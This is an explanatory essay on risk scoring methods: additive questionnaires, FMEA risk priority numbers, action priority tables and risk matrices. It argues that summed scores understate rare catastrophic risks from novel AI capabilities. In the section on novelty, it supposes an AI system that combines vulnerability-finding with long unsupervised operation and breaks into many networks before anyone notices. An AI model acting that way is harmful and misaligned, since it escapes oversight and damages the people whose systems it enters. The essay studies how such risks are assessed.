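# Why additive checklist risk scores miss tail risks from novel AI capabilities

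## What is an additive risk score, and what is a tail risk from a novel capability?

An additive risk score is the total of the points an assessor gives for each answer on a fixed list of questions, and that total determines a risk level. Many organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) start with such a questionnaire when deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. The scores are cheap and quick to produce, two assessors can compare their answers line by line, and a manager with no technical training can read the result. Engineers and statisticians have argued for decades about the value of adding points up this way. For AI, the argument is mostly about dangers that are unlikely, extremely harmful and new.

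Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items, each worth 0 to 5 points, for a maximum total of 100. A total of 25 or less means "low risk", 26 to 50 "moderate", 51 to 75 "high", and 76 or more "very high". Nineteen of the items cover ordinary matters such as data quality, privacy, record-keeping and human oversight. The last covers whether the system could help someone carry out an attack with mass casualties. An assessor finds small weaknesses in a new system on all nineteen ordinary items and gives each 1 point, then gives the mass-casualty item the maximum of 5. The total is 24, so the system is rated "low risk".

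The example is invented, but governments use this format. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is mandatory for automated decision systems under a federal directive, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. It sorts projects into four levels by the percentage of those points they receive, and anything up to 25% is Level I, "little to no impact". The tool covers administrative decisions about people rather than weapons, but it calculates its total in the same way.

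Written out, an additive score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here n is the number of items, x₁ is the points on the first item, w₁ is the weight the score's designers gave that item, and so on. In the example, n is 20 and every weight is 1. The score bands are the ranges used to convert S into a level.

The example shows compensation, in which low points on some items offset high points on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, links compensation to the weights. In a weighted sum, weights act as rates of exchange between items, although designers tend to think of them as measures of importance. With equal weights, a team that improves its record-keeping from 1 to 0 lowers the total by as much as a team that brings the mass-casualty item down from 5 to 4. Leaving the weights out is still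 a choice of weights, since it makes every item count equally, and the OECD warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters.

### Four ways to combine ratings

Designers can also multiply the ratings, look up the result in a table, or use the worst rating as the overall score. These methods differ in how much a single alarming answer affects the score.

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, engineers rank a hazard by severity, exposure (how often or how long a car is in the dangerous situation) and difficulty of control, then add the three ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that totals up to 6 fall in the lowest class, while 7, 8, 9 and 10 each have their own class, with steeply rising demands on the product. Unlike the items in the 20-item score, these three ranks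 all describe one hazard, and they are logarithmic, meaning that each step up stands for a multiple of the step before. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them, so the total roughly tracks severity times exposure times difficulty of control. A total that adds points for privacy to points for mass casualties does not track a product like this.

Failure analysts in manufacturing multiply three ratings to get a risk priority number. Multiplication spreads the results further apart, but Krisper points out that if the scale includes zero, a single zero makes the whole product zero. For index-builders who want high scores to compensate less for low ones, the OECD suggests the geometric mean, which for 20 ratings is the twentieth root of their product. This advice does not carry over directly to risk scores, because the geometric mean pulls the result towards low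 numbers, which are usually the bad ones in a country index but the good ones in a risk score. For nineteen ratings of 1 and a single 5, the ordinary average is 1.2 and the geometric mean is about 1.08, so the dangerous item counts for even less.

A risk matrix replaces arithmetic on the ratings with a table. The assessor picks a category for likelihood and another for severity, and the cell where they meet gives the risk level. In the matrix in *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, a catastrophic but improbable mishap is rated Medium, and so is a negligible one that happens frequently. The catastrophic category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million and has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one technician is in the same category as one that destroys a city. The format doesn't require a Medium rating for any catastrophic mishap, because whoever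 fills in the cells can mark the whole catastrophic column High.

US federal agencies classify their computer systems by the highest impact rating. Under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), they rate the impact of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each type of information a system holds. For each of these three properties, the system takes the highest rating given to any of its information, called the "high water mark". In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data, rated high for integrity and availability, and routine office data, rated low for all three properties. The whole system is rated high for integrity and availability, and the office data's low ratings don't reduce that. Clayton State University's *FIPS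 199*, a short guide to the standard, adds that the highest of the system's three ratings becomes its overall level.

Under this rule, a single 5 on the 20-item questionnaire would put the system in the top level, regardless of the other nineteen answers. A system with one 5 would get the same rating as a system with twenty, and one over-cautious assessor could put a harmless product in the top level.

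### What the numbers allow

Whether it makes sense to add or multiply ratings depends on what the numbers stand for. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the usual classification of measurement scales.

On an ordinal scale, numbers give only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have lost by a fraction of a second or by a minute. Stevens's own example is the hardness of minerals. We can find the median of such numbers, because the middle case stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or calendar dates, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Differences and averages make sense on this scale, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so it also allows multiplication and division. Probabilities,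 sums of money and numbers of deaths all belong on ratio scales.

Points from 0 to 5 are normally ordinal, so adding them can produce a ranking that depends on how the levels are labeled. For example, if system A scores 5 and 0 on two items and system B scores 3 and 3, A totals 5 and B totals 6, so B looks riskier. Relabeling the same six levels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order and changes no assessor's judgment, but A now totals 16 and B totals 8, so A looks riskier.

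Stevens thought that adding ordinal ratings was, strictly speaking, improper, but he conceded that it often leads to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, report that statisticians have generally rejected bans on methods by scale type, because experience shows that the forbidden calculations give useful answers. They retell a parable by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football shirt numbers and is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. Shirt numbers are only labels, which rank below ordinal numbers in Stevens's hierarchy, but averaging them is still a good way to test the accusation.

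Stevens noted that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal, so the case against a points total depends on how uneven the steps are, not just on whether the scale is ordinal. The steps may be close enough to even on a scale of customer satisfaction, but they can be very uneven on a scale of harm. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers one possible definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could kill thousands of people or do damage on the order of billions of dollars. If 4 points stand for one death and 5 for a catastrophe that kills thousands, the thousands of additional deaths add only one point to the total.

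### Expected loss and tail risk

Since probabilities and deaths are both on ratio scales, one can multiply them. Expected loss is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Imagine one hazard that has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person, and another that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The calculation is short:

- Frequent hazard: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths a year
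- Rare hazard: 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

The two expected losses are equal, but few people would call the two situations the same. The rare hazard is a tail risk, which is a risk of a very unlikely and very harmful outcome. The name comes from the graph of possible outcomes, where extreme events are at the thin end.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason. They proposed asking instead what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Risk is then the full list of scenarios with their probabilities and damages, and one can draw it as a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The frequent hazard has a 10% chance of causing at least one death, and the rare one has a 0.001% chance. For a thousand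 deaths or more, the frequent hazard's chance is zero, while the rare one's is still 0.001%. Reducing the curve to a single number loses this information, and reducing it to an adjective loses more. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly distinguishes qualitative assessments, which generally end in words such as "small", from quantitative ones, which can end in a probability distribution of outcomes.

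Expected loss does increase with the size of a disaster. If the rare hazard could kill 100,000 people, its expected loss would rise tenfold, to one death a year, but a questionnaire item already at its maximum of 5 would stay there. A points total may therefore be a poor guide to expected loss. Separately, expected loss, even when calculated correctly, leaves out how the harm is spread between ordinary years and terrible ones.

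Experience is little help with the rare hazard. Over ten years, the frequent hazard has about a 65% chance of killing someone, while the rare one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing any harm. An organisation that revises its questionnaire after each incident will probably learn about the frequent hazard within a decade or so, but it will almost certainly not learn about the rare one in time.

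### Three kinds of novelty

A novel capability is something an AI system can do that earlier systems could not and that the people who wrote the assessment may not have listed. This definition covers three different situations.

Sometimes a danger already on the checklist grows suddenly. An item on computer attacks might deserve 1 point for one model and 5 for its successor a few months later. The old score is then out of date, which a new assessment can fix if someone does it soon enough. *MIL-STD-882E*, a military safety standard, distinguishes new hazards discovered after a system enters service from known hazards whose risk turns out higher or lower than people thought. In both cases, the responsible authority must accept the revised risk.

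Listed abilities can also combine to create a risk that the score misses, even when every answer is correct and up to date. Suppose one item covers finding flaws in software and another covers working for days without supervision, and an assessor gives 2 points for each. A system with both abilities might break into many networks before anyone noticed. Its weighted sum would still be 4 points, because the formula has a term for each item but none for their combined effect.

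Some dangers are on nobody's list. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles where someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching in for his mail was risky, the man would have said of course not. Kaplan and Garrick took the general problem seriously because critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at US nuclear power plants. The critics argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are endless, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. This problem is usually called completeness uncertainty.

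Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but disagreed that reactors should therefore not be built, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They suggested adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the evidence, starting with the fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet. For a type of machine with a long operating record, that fact is some evidence that the probability is low, but it is very little evidence for a capability that appeared last month.

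Other scoring methods share this gap. Krisper, who otherwise argues strongly for quantitative methods, treats missing factors as a hard problem for them too. Garrick, in a later paper, named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. A questionnaire that omits a danger therefore has to be judged by whether other methods would have found it.

The two other methods that matter most for AI are capability thresholds and threat models. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in one domain that triggers safeguards or a review when a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds among the features that developers' policies share. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes threat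 modelling among its risk management practices, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Do additive scores rate an AI system as safe when its main danger is rare, catastrophic and new? If so, the cause could be the adding, the ratings or the list of questions. Thresholds and threat models may or may not catch the dangers that a total misses.

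## Why did failure analysts turn against the risk priority number?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for working out how a product or process could go wrong. The US government formally released it in 1949 as a military procedure, MIL-P-1629 (Flaig, *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2015). Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, 2022), and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. An FMEA can run to hundreds of lines, so teams need a way to decide what to fix first. Many use the risk priority number (RPN), which combines several ratings into one number, as a questionnaire total does. Engineers have been documenting its faults for more than twenty years.

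A typical analysis runs like this:

1. A team from several departments picks a product or process and agrees where the analysis starts and ends.
2. The team draws a diagram of the parts or steps.
3. For each part or step, the team lists the failure modes (what could go wrong), with their causes and effects.
4. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the three ratings.
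5. The team works on the failures with the highest products, then rates them again.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection (RPN = S × O × D), so it lies between 1 and 1,000. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reproduces the most common scales. Severity runs from 1, for no effect, through 5, for some customer dissatisfaction, to 10, for a sudden failure that threatens safety. Detection runs from 1, for a fault that designers have a proven way to find at the concept stage, to 10, for one that nobody knows how to find.

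An occurrence rating of 10 means that failure is almost certain, and a rating of 1 means that failure is unlikely and "History shows no failure". That wording is awkward for new technology, because a fault that hasn't happened yet has the same history as one that good design has ruled out. A reader who replied to Flaig's article said that teams with no experience of a process often give a high occurrence rating by default instead, until everything looks risky and the ranking is useless.

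Franceschini and Galetto's example is the cooling fan of a vehicle:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at the wrong angle, so the plant cannot complete the assembly | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Fan vibrates and makes a noise | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Motor burns out and cooling stops | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Fan sits crooked in its housing, so cooling stops or the motor burns out | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

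The most severe failure ranks last. That could be right, since it is also one of the two least frequent, but it depends on how much rarer a 2 is than a 6 and how much worse a 7 is than a 5, which the ratings don't specify.

### What multiplying does to the ratings

Bowles set out the main objections in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), including that the formula multiplies ordinal ratings as if they were quantities. Wheeler called the product of three such ratings "nonsense squared" in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011).

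Bowles also examined which values the RPN can take, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) go through the arithmetic in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products, so 88% of the values from 1 to 1,000 never occur. No RPN is a multiple of 11, for instance, because no rating has 11 as a factor. The possible values are also sparser near the top of the range, where the highest six are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720.

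The effect of a one-point change in one rating depends on the other ratings. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection has an RPN of 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Adding a point of severity raises the first RPN to 256 but the second only to 216.

The gaps do no harm by themselves, because a ranking depends only on order. Ties are hard to avoid when a formula combines three ratings into one number, so it matters more which failures are tied. Wheeler gives an example. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, fifteen give an RPN of 360 and 862 give a lower one. One of the fifteen is a dangerous fault that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common and that nobody can catch at that stage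 (4 × 9 × 10).

The RPN can even rank a rare, dangerous failure below a more frequent, minor one. Suppose failure A has a severity of 10, a threat to safety on the scale above, with an occurrence of 2 and a detection rating of 2. Failure B has a severity of 4, a minor nuisance, with an occurrence of 5 and a detection rating of 4. A's RPN is 40 and B's is 80, so the team works on B first.

A table from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, lists the failure rate for each occurrence rating. In the version in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a 2 means 1 failure in 150,000 and a 5 means 1 in 400. Among 1.5 million vehicles, A would therefore happen about 10 times and B about 3,750 times. B is 375 times as frequent, but its occurrence rating is only 2.5 times as high (5 ÷ 2). A threatens life and B is a nuisance, but A's severity rating is also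 only 2.5 times as high (10 ÷ 4). These ratios cancel out in the RPN, so the detection ratings decide which failure ranks higher.

If we ignore detection, A has the higher expected loss when one such failure does more than 375 times the harm of one nuisance. A fatal fault easily meets that condition. The RPN understates both differences, and the formula does not ensure that the two errors cancel out.

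Wheeler proposes writing the ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. The team rates each aspect from 1 to 5 and puts severity first, so a severe, rare and easily detected failure becomes 511 and outranks a 455. This "SOD code" keeps every combination distinct and ranks the most severe failures highest. One of Wheeler's readers questioned that ranking with an example on a longer scale, asking whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. The code always ranks the more severe failure higher, even when the other is only slightly milder and is much more frequent and harder to detect.

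Flaig would replace the severity rating with the cost of a failure and the occurrence rating with its probability. Both are true quantities, so multiplying them makes sense. But the formula then divides by 11 minus the detection rating, which is still an ordinal number.

### Two hospital teams, one process

A better formula would not help much if the ratings depend on who assigns them. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this by having two teams analyse the same process separately. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust, and each had seven members, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. They studied how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Both teams had the same start and end points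 and ground rules, met four times for 90 minutes each, and settled each rating by consensus.

The teams drew similar diagrams of the process, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, about a third of each, and the teams gave none of the 17 the same RPN. Giving the drug to the wrong patient had an RPN of 12 on one list, the lowest there, and 168 on the other. Giving a dose at the wrong time had RPNs of 100 and 576. No failure was in both teams' top five.

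Many organisations act only on failures that score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 168, the first team would have had three failures to work on and the second 34. At 200, the first team would have had none. The choice of cut-off is fairly arbitrary. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents, lists studies that set the limit for high risk at 65, 150 and 212.5, though they did not all use the same rating scales.

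Two teams are a small sample, and Shebl could not match their members' experience. One team had a laboratory manager and two pharmacists, while the other had four pharmacists. But real organisations also tend to choose their teams from whoever is available. The teams' severity and detection ratings for the shared failures already differed significantly, and multiplying the ratings magnified the disagreement.

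The ranking can also depend on how a single team arrives at its scores. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that a mathematical scoring procedure and a consensus procedure can rank failures differently. They lean towards consensus because it exposes disagreements so the team can discuss them.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber then checked the two teams' results against other evidence. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists on the wards found the same main steps that the teams had drawn. The lists of failures were less complete. Of the 22 relevant incidents in three years of the trust's reports, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports, which neither team had listed. A consultant who reviewed the lists identified other important omissions, such as not checking for allergies.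 The teams were experienced staff describing a routine process, so completeness uncertainty is not confined to new technology.

The teams also generally rated failures as more harmful and more frequent than the staff who had reported similar incidents did. The teams may still have been right, because hospital staff report few of the things that go wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found. The omitted doses are stronger evidence against the teams, since underreporting cannot explain why a failure was in the reports but not on their lists.

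### The action priority table

In 2019 the AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook for the car industry. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), one of the handbook's main changes was to replace the RPN with a rating called action priority. The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, it looks up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. A High calls for an improvement or a strong written justification for not making one. A Medium should have one or the other, while a Low requires neither.

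The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, which breaks the kind of tie Wheeler complained about. Barsalou compares a failure with ratings of 10, 6 and 2 to one with 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the action priority is High for the first, which could kill or seriously injure someone, and Low for the second, which customers would hardly notice.

For rare failures, the new table is less reassuring. Barsalou has redrawn it as a single grid, and this is the part for severity ratings of 9 and 10:

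| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Under the action priority system, a failure with the highest severity and the lowest occurrence is Low at every detection rating, even 10, which means nobody has any way to detect it. Failure A, with ratings of 10, 2 and 2, is also Low, the same as failure B, the nuisance. The reform did not fix the low ranking of rare catastrophes, and it made one case worse. Ratings of 10, 1 and 10 give an RPN of 100, which would trigger action at a company with a cut-off of 100, but the action priority is Low.

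One defence of that bottom row is that a low occurrence rating may mean, as Barsalou notes, that the cause cannot happen at all, for example because a fixture makes it impossible to insert a part the wrong way round. In that case there is nothing left to fix. But on the older scales a 1 can also mean a failure rate below 1 in 1.5 million, or just that no failures have been recorded. Whether the Low is justified depends on the reason for the 1, which the table does not record.

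The older car-industry method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). A company that drops this safeguard and relies on the table alone loses some protection against severe, rare failures.

Some of these failures may never be entered in the FMEA table. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the new handbook, tells teams to keep to reasonable causes and adds that "Extreme events are not considered." A rare catastrophe can therefore be left out before anyone rates it, though the advice may be sensible for simple products such as door hinges, where teams could otherwise spend weeks on very unlikely causes. Barsalou also mentions that FMEA does not consider complicated failures that arise when several events happen together.

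The new table doesn't necessarily reduce the workload either. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings, with every value from 1 to 10 equally common. With an RPN cut-off of 100, 5,141 of them required action. Acting on every High and Medium required 5,275 actions, which is not a significant difference, while acting on the Highs alone required 3,199. Real ratings are less evenly spread, so a company's own figures would differ.

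### The case for keeping the number

Many practitioners still defend the RPN, and a 2021 standard from SAE, the automotive engineering society, lets companies choose between it and action priority. One reader told Wheeler that the RPN is an aid to engineering judgment, not a replacement for it, and that books on FMEA already tell teams to act on any threat to life regardless of the other ratings. Another reader sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the RPN only within each class. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) reviews several replacement formulas, finds that each solves some problems but introduces others, and concludes that the classical RPN is still suitable in many cases.

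Others argue that the discussion matters more than the score. Members of Shebl's teams said the exercise let them examine a process thoroughly with colleagues from other professions. Shebl and colleagues accept that scores might help guide such a team, but they warn that lowering the RPN can become the goal instead of protecting patients. Even Wheeler, who never uses FMEA, concedes that doing one before production, when there are no data, is better than doing nothing.

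This argument is a good defence of FMEA but a weaker one of the RPN, because a team could hold the same discussion without multiplying anything. The number also stops being just an aid once an organisation adopts a cut-off, because failures below the cut-off get no attention unless somebody makes a special case for them.

### Sums, products and logarithms

AI questionnaires usually add points instead of multiplying them, so it might seem that they escape this criticism. The two operations are closely related, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

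log(S × O × D) = log S + log O + log D

Ranking failures by their RPN therefore gives the same order as adding the logarithms of their ratings, so the RPN is in effect a sum with different points assigned to each rating. Ordinary sums share the ordinal problem and the disagreement between teams. They don't have the gaps, since the sum of three ratings from 1 to 10 can be any whole number from 3 to 30. But ties become more common, and Ciani and colleagues count up to 75 combinations with the same total.

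Adding the ratings penalises a severe but rare failure less than multiplying them does. Failure A (10, 2, 2) has a sum of 14 and failure B (4, 5, 4) has 13, so A now narrowly ranks first. Ratings of 10, 1 and 1 have the same sum as three 4s, but a product of 10 rather than 64. For any given sum, the product is largest when the ratings are equal, so multiplying favours failures that are moderate in every respect over those that are extreme in one.

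Addition is the correct operation if the ratings are logarithmic, as they roughly are in the ISO 26262 standard for cars. Suppose each extra point of severity means ten times the harm and each extra point of occurrence means ten times the frequency. A failure with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 1 then has an expected loss of 10⁹ × 10¹ = 10¹⁰ units, a hundred times the 10⁸ units expected from a failure with two 4s. Adding the ratings correctly ranks the first failure higher (10 against 8), but multiplying them ranks the second higher (16 against 9).

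Braband's *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept* (2004) proposed a risk priority number along these lines. Ciani and colleagues report that the 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes this sum for when teams can rate on a logarithmic scale.

The AIAG's occurrence ratings are close to logarithmic at the rare end, where each step from 1 to 3 means ten times as many failures. The steps shrink to a factor of five in the middle and 1.5 at the top, where the failure rate goes from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. Adding these ratings is therefore more accurate than multiplying them, but still not exact. Steps on the severity scale don't represent multiples of harm. The scale goes from a very dissatisfied customer at 8 to a hazard at 10, so an accident that kills one person and one that kills thousands both get a 10. On a logarithmic scale with tenfold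 steps, the second would get at least three more points.

Designers can also use points that rise steeply with each rating, then add them. Ciani and colleagues describe a formula by Chang and colleagues that, with equal weights, comes to 3ˢ + 3ᴼ + 3ᴰ. A fault rated 10 for severity and 1 for both occurrence and detection then scores 59,055, just above the 59,049 for three 9s, so one extreme rating can dominate the sum. But unless the designers give severity more weight than occurrence, a trivial, easily detected fault that happens constantly also scores 59,055.

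## How well do points scorecards and risk matrices work?

Adding points has a better record than the history of FMEA might suggest, and a much better one than risk matrices. Psychologists have compared simple sums with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the sums have usually been more accurate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed this research and found that even a sum with equal weights tends to predict better than the experts do.

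### Sums against experts

A linear model is a weighted sum, like the additive risk score S. Dawes calls it "proper" if a statistician has chosen the weights to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights come from anywhere else, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. A questionnaire whose designers picked the weights themselves is therefore an improper linear model.

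One of Dawes's examples comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students from 1, for dropping out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding. The admissions committee's earlier ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of three facts from the application (exam score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was) had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is shaky, because only 23 of the students had comparable ratings, but other studies that Dawes cites point the same way:

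| What the judges predicted | Judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
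| The value of an ellipse under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Individually, only five of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis did better than equal weights. In another study, 43 loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, while using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave 80% accuracy.

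The debate began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl comparing clinical judgment with statistical prediction. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed it. Dawes searched the literature and found no study in which experts beat a statistical formula that used the same information. An expert who notices something the formula leaves out, however, might still do better.

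Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and rating the relevant factors but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients and then gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the same doctors' feature ratings did predict survival.

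The exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are unrelated and equally variable, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tried random weights, requiring only that each factor count in the right direction. On average, these predicted about as well as formulas that imitated the judges' own weighting. For this kind of prediction, a designer who has no evidence about weights can make them equal with little loss of accuracy.

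### When a sum can be trusted

These results depend on several conditions. One is that each factor must push the outcome in one direction, whatever the values of the others, which Dawes calls a "conditionally monotone" relationship. For example, good grades should be a favourable sign whether an applicant's exam scores are high or low. If a factor is reassuring in some cases and alarming in others, no single weight is right for it.

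The factors also need comparable units. Exam scores ran from 500 to 800 for serious applicants and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding them directly would have made the grades almost irrelevant. Dawes therefore standardised each factor first, by measuring how far each case was from the average relative to the usual spread. A questionnaire's points are still ordinal even if it looks standardised because every item is scored from 0 to 5.

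Dawes's rule of thumb is that weights fitted to data need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The 20-item questionnaire in the earlier example would need 300 to 400 AI systems whose eventual effects were known.

Organisations also need outcomes to check that a score works and keeps working. Retail banks use scorecards to decide how to treat customers, and can later see who repaid. Hand, in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, says that the scorecards' predictive power still declines gradually, so banks have to monitor it. The outcome measure must also be independent of the score. Dawes predicted marital happiness by subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In the first study, two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The correlation between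 the score and happiness was 0.40 in one later study, but 0.81 in another, where couples rated their happiness after keeping the tally. Dawes suspected that the tally had influenced the ratings, and Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises asking about happiness first. An organisation could make the same mistake if it checks its risk scores against the opinions of people who have seen them.

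Weak interactions between factors barely reduce the accuracy of an additive score. The experiment with ellipses is a good test because the hidden formula consisted entirely of products (ij + jk + ik, for size, eccentricity and grayness). An equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values over the cases in the experiment, where increasing any of the three factors raised the true value.

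Scorecards may work less well in computer security. Shostack + Friends Blog (2009) argues that a simple scorecard can approximate risk only where small changes in the inputs make small changes in the result, and describes the landscape of security risk as "rugged" instead. For example, if a network has nine good locks and one open door, the open door can matter more than all nine locks, so adding up their quality gives the wrong answer.

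Dawes would add points even when nobody can measure the outcome, and gives an example from Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts then rated each bullet on stopping power, likely injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet selected this way was both more effective and less harmful than the existing one, and the city adopted it. This is limited evidence for equal weights, since Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to another and any weighting would have chosen one of those eight. The example better supports separating questions of value from questions of fact.

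Denver also had to choose the best option from a list. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations don't account for how harmful different mistakes are. Dawes replied that a university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and a correlation is a good measure of ranking. This answers the objection for admissions but not for risk assessment, where someone must decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use. If a score ranked thousands of ordinary systems almost perfectly but missed the one that causes a disaster, the miss would barely lower its correlation.

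Douglas Hubbard, a consultant and author on measurement, considers most common risk scoring methods "borderline or worthless", but he accepts Dawes's results. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) explains that Hubbard exempts scores like Dawes's because they use observations and real measures, and because researchers check the predictions against what happens.

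### Cox's case against risk matrices

Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. He then examined how well they would perform, measured against expected loss, if every hazard were in the correct cell.

Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A simple case shows why the share is so small. Take a matrix with three rows and three columns, where both scales run from 0 to 1. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair falls into one of these groups:

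- **Same colour (about 43% of pairs):** the colours give no ranking at all.
- **One red and one green (about 12%):** the red hazard always has the higher expected loss.
- **One yellow and one of another colour (about 44%):** the ranking is usually right, but it can be wrong.

Cox's figure therefore means that a reader who sees only a matrix's colours can seldom be sure which of two hazards is worse, not that matrices are wrong nine times out of ten.

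Cox also proved that, for a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only the colouring described above meets three requirements. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, another post on Eight to Late, sets them out. Every red hazard should have a higher expected loss than every green one. A small rise in the ratings should not take a hazard straight from green to red. Hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

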